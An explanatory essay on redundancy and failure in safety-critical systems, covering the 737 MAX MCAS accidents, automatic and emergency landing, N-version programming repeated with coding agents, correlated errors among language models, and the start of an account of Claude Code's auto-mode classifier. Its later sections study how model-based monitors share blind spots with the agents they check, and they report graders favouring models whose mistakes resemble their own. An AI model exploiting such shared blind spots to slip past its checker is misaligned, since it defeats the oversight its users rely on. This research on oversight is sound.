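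The crew discussed the cutout switches and used them, which stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim. The aircraft was still trimmed too far nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back. They found that trimming by hand did not work, probably because air loads on the tail make the manual trim wheel very hard to turn at high speed. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder logged two brief nose-up trim movements, consistent with the crew having turned the electric trim back on. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the aircraft began its final dive. It crashed about six minutes after take-off, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

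### What the reviews found

On both Lion Air flights, the pilots pulled back on the column within two or three seconds of the first activation, about as quickly as Boeing had assumed. But the "major" hazard rating also depended on the pilots trimming away all the force every time, and recognising a runaway stabiliser if the movements continued. This was hard to recognise because a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilots trimmed, then paused for five seconds before it could activate again. KNKT also thought the noise of the stick shaker might have hidden the sound of the trim wheel moving.

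In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore had an easier task, with no stick shaker and no warnings about speed or altitude. The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. A joint study by the FAA and industry had noted in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

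The NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA included making Boeing and other manufacturers reconsider their assumptions with all the likely alerts present, developing validated ways to test such assumptions, and requiring aircraft systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action. In its announcement, the NTSB (2019) said it was not analysing the pilots' actions.

In October, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA had set up that included foreign regulators and NASA, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel found that the FAA could not properly assess Boeing's certification plans because it knew too little about MCAS and had "limited involvement" in overseeing it (summarised in AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, some of whom faced "undue pressures".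 The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists (Insurance Journal, 2019) and that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators.

According to KNKT, Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the wider use of MCAS and sent the agency an updated description of the system, but did not update the safety assessment for the stabiliser. The FAA's flight-control specialists may therefore not have known about the 2.5-degree limit.

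The NTSB and the panel point to different remedies, and neither would have been enough on its own. Specialists who knew about the new limit might have questioned it, but they would have judged it using the same assumptions about pilots. Better assumptions would have helped only if Boeing had applied them to the final version of the system.

### The dispute over crews and maintenance

KNKT listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610, several of them unrelated to Boeing's design. The repair company Xtra Aerospace had most likely miscalibrated the sensor. The engineer who installed it did not record the test values, and Boeing later showed that a sensor with this error should have failed the test. The previous crew did not log that the stick shaker had run throughout their flight or that they had used the cutout switches. KNKT also found poor coordination between the accident pilots, and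 the first officer's training records showed earlier problems with checklists and aircraft handling.

Investigators disagreed more openly about Ethiopian 302. Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB) gave the probable cause as MCAS acting on false sensor data in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB wanted to add the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor management of engine thrust. It also wanted to list the airline's failure to prepare its pilots as a contributing factor. The NTSB (2022) published its comments itself because the EAIB had left them out.

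The NTSB also concluded that an impact, most likely with a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. It called the bureau's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to airlines four months before the crash. France's BEA agreed about the role of MCAS, but in *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023) it asked for more analysis of the crew's performance before MCAS activated. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had played a greater role than the design.

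The criticism of the crews is partly justified. The evening flight in Indonesia shows that pilots could survive the failure, and the Ethiopian crew had guidance that the Lion Air crews lacked. But this does little to justify the major rating, because a severity rating has to allow for broken sensors, technicians' mistakes and crews of varying ability. Pilots on all three flights described here worked against MCAS from its first activation, yet everyone aboard two of the flights died.

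### The redesign

The FAA (2022) identified three safety issues in MCAS itself: the single sensor, the repeated commands after a reset and the amount by which MCAS could move the stabiliser. Boeing changed the software to deal with each:

1. The flight computers compare both sensors. If the readings differ too much, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight.
2. MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot act again until the angle has returned to normal.
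3. MCAS can no longer move the stabiliser so far that the pilot cannot control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone.

When the two sensors disagree, the computers cannot determine which is wrong, so they can only turn MCAS off. This is reasonable because a pilot can fly the aircraft without it, and Auto GCAS also switches itself off when its data are doubtful. Comparing the sensors would not detect an error that affected both equally, such as a miscalibration by the same workshop. The second and third changes would limit the harm in that case because they apply whatever the sensors read. They also restore the limit on harm that Boeing relied on in 2012, without depending on pilots to reverse every MCAS movement with trim.

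Boeing also fixed the missing disagreement alert, and the FAA required pilots to train for an MCAS failure in a simulator before the aircraft returned to service.

### Changes in law and guidance

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of large aeroplanes must now tell the FAA about the functions and failure modes of any system that operates critical flight controls, or changes the flight path, without a command from the crew. The FAA must also approve the individual employees who do certification work on its behalf. These provisions address the panel's findings that the FAA had poor knowledge of MCAS and that Boeing's staff were under pressure.

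Under the Act, the FAA also could not certify a new airliner from December 2022 onward unless it had a modern alerting system to help pilots prioritize multiple alerts. Congress exempted two versions of the MAX that were still awaiting certification as the deadline approached. In return, it required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings.

The Act and the FAA's August 2024 revisions to its system safety rules and guidance remain in force in 2026. The revised guidance still lets manufacturers assume that crews respond correctly to a recognisable warning. Boeing could have argued in 2012 that MCAS met this standard, because it considered a moving trim wheel and a heavier column to be obvious warnings. Whether the standard would now stop a similar design depends on how realistic a test the FAA demands. Nuclear inspectors at Salem Unit 2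 set a useful example by objecting that no crew had shown it could cope with the most demanding case.

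## Automatic landing when no pilot can take over

Boeing's safety case for MCAS relied on pilots correcting the aircraft within seconds. Pilots landing in dense fog may be seconds from touchdown and unable to see the runway, so regulators decide in advance how much of the landing to leave to the crew.

In an automatic landing, the autopilot follows radio beams down to the runway, raises the nose to soften the touchdown and, in some aircraft, steers along the runway until the aircraft has slowed. Pilots often have a decision height, at which they must abandon the landing unless they can see the runway or its lights. Category III landings, the class for the worst visibility, have a decision height below 100 feet or none at all.

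### Fail-passive and fail-operational systems

US guidance on approving these systems is in the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, which the agency lists as issued in May 2026. It defines a fail-passive system as one whose failure causes no significant change in the aircraft's path or attitude. The autopilot detects the fault and disconnects with a warning. The aircraft must be properly trimmed then, so the pilot does not have to push or pull hard on the controls as the MAX crews did. The pilot then lands by hand or climbs away (a go-around). A manual landing is realistic because the pilot has already seen the runway at the decision height, often 50 feet.

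A fail-operational system can complete the landing after any single component fails. It needs this ability only below the alert height, which designers set based on the characteristics of the aircraft and its landing system. The crew abandons the approach if a redundant part fails above that height, but the landing continues if the failure occurs below it. The crew does not have to see the runway to continue below an alert height, as they would with a decision height.

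An airliner approaching at 140 knots on a normal three-degree slope descends about 12 feet every second. From 200 feet, where the FAA starts its failure calculations for fail-operational systems, it has about 16 seconds before touchdown, and from 50 feet about four. In that time a pilot would have to notice the failure, take the controls and work out where the aircraft was, possibly from instruments alone.

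In thick fog, pilots cannot reliably finish a landing themselves, but they can still abandon it and climb away. The FAA's operating criteria require a safe go-around to be possible from any point on the approach, except after failures that are extremely improbable. Pilots must also be able to disconnect the automatic landing system by pushing or pulling the controls with one hand.

Below the alert height, the FAA requires the system to suppress any alert that it has dropped from fail-operational to fail-passive. The best response at that point is to let the landing continue, and an alert might prompt a needless takeover. The crew still gets a warning if the whole system fails. This situation differs from that of the 737 MAX, whose pilots lacked fault information they needed in order to act.

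### The failure rates regulators demand

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets similar limits in *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022). The table combines EASA's limit for fail-passive systems with the FAA's other limits.

| Event | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|
| A fail-passive system stops controlling the landing below the decision height | 1 in 1,000 approaches |
| A fail-operational system fails completely below 200 feet, with a warning | 1 in 10 million |
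| A fail-operational system fails completely without a warning | 1 in 1 billion |
| A system with no fault touches down with its outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centreline | 1 in 1 million |

The limit for losing a fail-operational system is 10,000 times stricter than for a fail-passive one, presumably because pilots using a fail-operational system may never see the runway. At 70 feet from the centerline, the distance in the last row, the wheels are five feet from the edge of a runway 150 feet wide.

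The alert height makes the strict limits achievable because the redundant parts have to keep working only for a short time. Suppose one autopilot channel fails once in 10,000 flight hours. Its chance of failing in the last 16 seconds is about 1 in 2.2 million, which is too high for the 1 in 10 million limit. If the system has two channels, either of which can land the aircraft, it meets the limit even if 5 per cent of failures disable both, because the aircraft then loses both about once in 45 million landings. But if one channel had already failed unnoticed, the chance of losing the other would again be 1 in 2.2 million. The FAA therefore requires designers to deal with hidden faults before the aircraft reaches 200 feet.

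Adding a second channel is not always enough, because two channels that disagree may both disconnect, much as the redesigned MCAS switches off when its sensors differ. EASA requires special precautions against redundant parts disengaging together. Designers commonly use three channels or two self-checking pairs.

The FAA similarly warns that combining two fail-passive systems does not necessarily produce a fail-operational one. Some aircraft combine a fail-passive autopilot with a head-up display that guides the pilot through a manual landing. The manufacturer must demonstrate that a pilot can land safely after either system fails below the alert height. EASA adds that a faulty display must not lead the pilot to disconnect a working autopilot.

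The FAA compares all these systems with a healthy crew in good conditions. An automatic landing must be at least as safe as an ordinary manual landing in visual conditions. Manufacturers may not factor in how rarely pilots use the system when they calculate its safety.

### Emergency autoland in light aircraft

Many light aircraft have only one pilot, and if that pilot collapses, the passengers may not know how to land. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, introduced an emergency system called Autoland in 2019. According to King Air Magazine, the FAA certified it in 2020 for the Piper M600, the Cirrus Vision Jet and the Daher TBM 940. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had it (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

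A passenger or pilot can start Autoland with a button. It can also start by itself when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft, for example after a loss of cabin pressure has triggered an automatic emergency descent. It first warns the pilot, who can cancel the activation by responding. A pilot who recovers later can still take over by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

Autoland weighs an airport's distance against the length of its runway, according to BNT's *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, a report from Bulgarian national television. It also considers weather, terrain and fuel. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes the destination as the nearest airport, but the nearest runway may be too short.

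A synthetic voice then announces the aircraft's destination and arrival time to controllers and nearby pilots, and the transponder sends an emergency code. Controllers cannot direct Autoland, so they have to move other traffic out of its way. After landing, the system brakes to a stop and gives passengers exit instructions. Auto GCAS returns control after a few seconds, but Autoland can continue without any human action until the aircraft reaches a safe state, stationary on a runway.

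### The first emergency use

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet, according to a statement by its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, quoted in Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025). The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, announcing on the way that it would land on runway 30R in 19 minutes. Nobody was hurt.

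Early reports and the automated radio messages said that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator denied it. Accounts also differ on what triggered Autoland. In Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*, Chris Townsley, the operator's chief executive, said that Autoland activated on its own after the cabin altitude exceeded safe levels. AVweb's headline, *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, suggests that the pilots activated it. Gate Checked says the emergency descent began automatically and the pilots then allowed Autoland to take over. These accounts are consistent if the emergency descent and Autoland both started automatically and the pilots chose not to cancel the landing.

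The operator called that choice a "conservative judgment". The aircraft was flying in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and the pilots did not know why the pressure had failed. The operator also mentioned the all-or-nothing design of Garmin's emergency systems, which meant the pilots could not keep the automatic landing and take back only the radio or the choice of route. They monitored the system and, according to Townsley, were ready to resume manual control if it malfunctioned.

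Neither Garmin nor the FAA has settled the remaining questions. Garmin confirmed the activation and the successful landing, and promised more details "at the appropriate time", according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025). The FAA said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that an emergency autoland system "was activated", but it did not say how. SlashGear reported that the FAA was investigating. No official report on the cause appears to have followed, so the account of the crew's condition and reasoning comes almost entirely from their employer.

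As of October 2026, this was still the only recorded emergency use, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). One success shows that the system can work outside tests, but most of the evidence for its reliability has to come from certification testing.

### Comparing the system with no pilot

Autoland can be worth having even if it flies less well than a healthy crew, because it is meant for emergencies in which the realistic alternative is a passenger at the controls. A system that usually lands safely is clearly better than an untrained passenger who usually does not. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that a passenger safely landed a King Air C90A in 2024 after its pilot suffered a fatal cardiac arrest, but few owners would choose to depend on a passenger to do this.

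By the operator's account, both pilots on the Colorado flight were able to fly, so it was not such a case. Whether automatic activation is still justified depends on how often it happens when the crew can fly, and on how much worse Autoland is than they are. Suppose Autoland crashes in 1 of every 100 landings, an aircraft without a pilot crashes 90 times in 100, and a healthy crew almost never crashes. These figures are invented, and the first probably overstates Autoland's crash rate.

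| Activations with an incapacitated pilot, out of 1,000 | Crashes without Autoland | Crashes if Autoland always completes the landing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 11 | About 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 45 | 10 |

On these assumptions, Autoland saves more aircraft than it loses if more than about 11 in 1,000 activations are genuine. If passengers could land safely half the time, the threshold would rise to about 20 in 1,000. Autoland can therefore be worthwhile even if most activations are unnecessary, though passengers whose pilot could still fly would bear some of the risk.

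The table leaves out cancellation by able pilots, which is the main protection against an unnecessary landing. A pilot in cruise usually has minutes to respond and can regain manual control by disconnecting the autopilot. The MAX crews had much less time. Taking over close to the ground would be harder for an Autoland pilot too, especially in cloud.

Waiting for certainty that the pilot cannot fly could take too long. At 23,000 feet, a pilot without extra oxygen has only minutes of useful consciousness and may feel fine while becoming confused. Autoland therefore acts without the pilot's approval but lets the pilot cancel, though a confused pilot could still cancel a landing that was needed.

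An unnecessary activation also affects people outside the aircraft. In Colorado, controllers had to plan around an aircraft that was incorrectly broadcasting that its pilot was incapacitated, while its crew could use the radio only within the system's limits. The harm was small compared with a crash, but the broadcast would have been more accurate if it had distinguished "no response" from "incapacitated".

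### Why EASA did not extend the argument to airliners

EASA has approved emergency autoland, most recently on the single-engine Pilatus PC-12 Pro (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). But it has not accepted that automation can replace the second pilot of an airliner for long periods. Manufacturers had proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests away from the controls. This could reduce the number of pilots an airline needs on long flights.

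An EASA study published in 2025 concluded that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that having one pilot fly while the other rests would be as safe as having two at the controls. The risks it identified included fatigue, the loss of cross-checking between pilots and the pilot on duty becoming incapacitated. The resting pilot could return, but might need several minutes after waking to think clearly, and would also have to reach the cockpit and understand the situation.

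For an airliner, the comparison differs from the one that justifies Autoland because the airline can provide a second pilot. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours and an automatic system then fails to land safely once in 100 attempts. In a light aircraft where no one else can land, the system reduces fatal accidents from this cause from one in a million hours to one in 100 million. If an airliner relied on the same system alone, one in 100 million would be ten times the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The airline would also have created a new risk by removing someone who could have taken over.

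Supporters of reduced crews can reasonably answer that two pilots also make mistakes, and that better automation might prevent more accidents than a second pilot does. EASA's conclusion does not rule this out, because it concerns current cockpits. To win approval for a new cockpit, a manufacturer would have to compare its safety with that of two working pilots, including the errors they catch in each other's work.

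## Programs written separately that fail together: the Knight-Leveson experiment repeated with coding agents

A second pilot or a second computer program can catch the first one's mistakes only if the two seldom make the same mistake at the same time. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The programs run side by side, and a voter accepts the output that most of them produce.

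By the mid-1980s engineers already relied on comparing separately written programs to detect errors. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways set signals to red when two programs gave different results. Both designs were dangerous only if the two programs were wrong in the same way, and nobody had properly tested how often that happened.

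### The 1986 experiment

In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported a test in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Each program read a set of radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

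The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a reference program. Any difference counted as a failure.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. At least three programs failed on 704 of the 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

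About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults that the researchers first analysed all involved students from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did.

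Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. One can fairly object that most of the students had little professional experience, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and there was only one problem. However, the student with the most experience of real-time systems also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers cannot assume that versions fail independently when they calculate reliability, and they accepted that N-version programming may still be useful.

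### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program written by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is the chance that one program fails. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)², so over all inputs:

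P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than that, even if the programmers never met. The beta-factor model used earlier for Salem's breakers assumes a cause that disables every channel at once, but Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes only that some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies similar reasoning to hardware, where operating conditions vary instead of inputs.

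Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered forced diversity, in which developers write programs by deliberately different methods. The inputs most likely to cause failure then differ from one method to another. For example, one method might fail on 2 per cent of one half of the inputs and never on the other half, while a second method does the reverse. Each fails on 1 per cent of all inputs, so independence predicts that both will fail on one input in 10,000, but they never fail together. In theory, forced diversity can therefore make joint failures rarer than independence predicts, but it is hard to find methods whose weaknesses really differ.

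### A builder and a checker

The same mathematics applies when one program or person does a job and another checks it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets it out for AI models that write software and models that test it. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder makes an error on input x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses that error. If the two work separately on any given input, the error escapes with probability b(x)t(x). By the definition of covariance, the average over all inputs is:

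P(escape) = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the checker tends to be weak on the same inputs as the builder.

Suppose both fail 1 per cent of the time on 90 per cent of inputs and 50 per cent of the time on the other 10 per cent. Each has an average error rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. If their failures were independent, errors would escape on 5.9% × 5.9%, or about 0.35 per cent, of inputs. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5 per cent. The table compares this figure with those for two other checkers that have the same average error rate.

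| Where the checker is weak | Inputs with an escaped error | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| Equally everywhere | 0.35 per cent | The same |
| On the same tenth of inputs as the builder | 2.5 per cent | About 7 times as many |
| On a different tenth of inputs | 0.11 per cent | Less than a third |

Almost all the escapes in the second row come from the hard tenth of inputs. If the checker made no errors on the easy inputs, its average error rate would fall to 5 per cent, but the escape rate would still be 2.5 per cent.

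Ordinary testing could easily fail to reveal this problem. A tester who planted errors at random would find that the checker missed 5.9 per cent of them. In use, it would miss about 43 per cent of the builder's errors, because the builder makes most of them on inputs where the checker is also weak. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio of the second miss rate to the first, which is about 7 here and would be 1 if the builder and checker failed independently.

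### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Each model attempted to write the program from the original specification in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs. Most of the other attempts failed because the agent produced no usable program or one that crashed immediately.

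Twenty-seven of the 48 programs made no errors, while the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

The comparison understates how closely the failures overlap. The worst program accounts for more than half of all the failures, and so for most of the overlap expected if the programs failed independently. Without it, the expected number of joint failures would be only about 31, but at least 419 would remain. Within each of the three languages, programs failed together on 419 inputs. These must be almost the same inputs for each language, because only 429 inputs caused joint failures altogether.

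One geometric mistake caused most of these shared failures. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that can contain three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is far larger than necessary when the points lie almost in a line. Using another language or agent system often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs sometimes failed, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

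Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis of the faults only weakly supports this. They found that an ambiguity in the conditions involving angles caused a smaller group of failures. The circle mistake came from using the wrong method for a requirement that seems clear enough.

### Whether voting still helps

Ron and colleagues also tested every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, using a majority vote to decide each group's output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68 per cent of groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs, and the worst group failed 419 times.

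Much of the improvement came from outvoting the one very poor program. The published figures are consistent with 18 programs sharing the same 419 failures, so that any group containing two of them fails on all 419. If so, and the worst program is left out, a single program fails about 173 times on average and a group of three about 136 times, only about a fifth fewer.

Voting worked much better on the students' programs than on the agents'. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the 1986 data that voting made failures 19 times rarer on average, or 11 times rarer without the worst program. For the agents' programs, voting made failures three times rarer, or about 1.3 times rarer without the worst program. This is probably because the students made many different mistakes, while the agents mostly made the same one.

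Littlewood and colleagues were replying to Les Hatton, who had argued in 1997 that three ordinary programs were a better investment than one excellent one. Hatton expected the benefit of voting to grow as programs improved. The 1986 data broadly fit this expectation, but in a later experiment with 20 programs the benefit tended to shrink as programs improved. The benefit in that experiment ranged from about 2 to 64 times, depending on which sensor failures the experimenters simulated. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody could reliably tell in advance whether the benefit would grow or shrink.

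In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, using 224 programming-contest problems instead of a single anti-missile problem. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages, in response to three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then checked whether the rest failed on the same inputs. On ordinary inputs, about 66 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72 per cent.

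Average reliability, which counts a problem as solved only if every test comes out right, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three voting and 0.91 with five. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much of the gain possible under independence voting actually delivered:

| How the researchers chose the programs | Share of possible gain, three programs | Share of possible gain, five programs |
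|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models therefore helped most, mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Even programs that failed on different inputs often contained the same fault. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of these patterns came from the same flawed approach.

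No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. The strongest pair reached a reliability of 0.97, while one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but there is no way to tell which one from a vote.

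Voting is therefore clearly better than picking a program at random, but it can be worse than using the best one. It is useful when nobody knows which program is best. In the repeated anti-missile experiment, 27 of the 48 programs had no observed failures, but all 48 had passed the acceptance tests, so a buyer who had seen only those results could not have identified the 27. If one model has a long record of being better than the others, adding weaker voters may make the results worse.

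Voting provides much less support for a claim of extreme reliability. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours, well within aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. But a shared fault that appeared once in 10 million hours would exceed that limit, and ruling it out by testing would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels.

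### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

If models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, adding a second model will help less over time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found this growing similarity in mistakes among 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They grouped models of similar accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers.

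Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers corrected for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 90 per cent of ten-option questions correctly would agree on about 81 per cent of the answers by chance. If they actually agreed on 90 per cent, their similarity would be about 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

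Later studies also found that models' errors overlap heavily, but they differ on whether the overlap grows as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, as Goel and colleagues had, that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. For code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models had more distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker models shared. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also found less overlap between the best models. Most of the frontier models' error patterns correlated at about 0.90, but those of the two best correlated at only 0.12. This is weak evidence of a general trend because it comes from only 62 tasks and one such pair.

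The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. A multiple-choice question can have one tempting wrong answer, while a program can go wrong in many more ways. In the Colombian study, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. None of these studies shows whether mistakes will become more alike as models improve further, and Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models.

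In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical among people. Some overlap is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The comparison with people is fair only if the earlier research measured their errors in the same way.

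### From generated programs to agents that act

The programming experiments are unusually well controlled because the specification is fixed, every input has a reference answer, and each program runs on the same tests. They are strong evidence that using a different vendor, language or prompt does not by itself make failures independent.

These results are less informative about agents taking live actions. Three agents would have to vote on proposed commands before running any, since they cannot each delete a database and then compare results. Several different commands might be acceptable, so there may be no majority even when all three agents are right. An agent's first mistake can also change the files or data it works with next. Ron and colleagues exclude failures such as network outages and crashing tools, which an agent has to deal with.

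The evidence on models checking other models is more direct but still limited. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to the grader's, even after the researchers controlled for how accurate those models were. One grader rated a model from its own family as 71 per cent correct and a more capable model from another developer as 67 per cent.

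The model that checks commands in Claude Code has to decide whether a command is safe, which is a different task from grading quiz answers. Errors may be easier to recognise than to avoid, in which case the checker could do much better than these studies suggest. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has directly measured whether models fail together across writing, defending and testing software.

A checker that works by a different method is more likely to fail independently of a coding agent than another language model is. For example, a fixed rule can block every deletion outside one folder without relying on a model to recognise which deletions are harmful. Ghanem argues that, for the types of fault they cover, such tools avoid the blind spots that models share. This rule would not stop a harmful change inside the folder.

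Testing on random inputs also doesn't measure the risk from people who look for weaknesses. In the worked example, 2.5 per cent of inputs produce an escaped error, but an attacker who learned to send only inputs from the hard tenth would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

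## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier in place of human approval

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits a programmer's files, runs commands and uses the network. In Manual mode it asks for permission before most of these actions. In auto mode a second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews them instead and can block them. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, ran or commissioned nearly all the studies that favour auto mode.

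Anthropic released the mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it available to all users on 10 July. On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for people using Claude through Anthropic's API or Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, to give administrators time to review the change. Users who had set a different default kept it. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Sessions started by scripts or other programs, and those using a configuration for the US health-privacy law HIPAA, still started in Manual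 mode.

### Which actions reach the classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts actions into three groups:

- Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files and searching code, always run. So do actions covered by a narrow permission that the user has set, such as running a code formatter.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because programmers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier copies.
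- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, changes to files outside the project and the starting of further agents.

Users can also list commands that Claude Code must always block or always ask about, and these rules apply before the classifier. Even in the mode that skips almost every other check, Claude Code won't automatically approve deleting certain critical folders, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Auto mode also suspends broad permissions such as "run any Python program", because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

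The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same information before deciding. At launch the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's general-purpose models.

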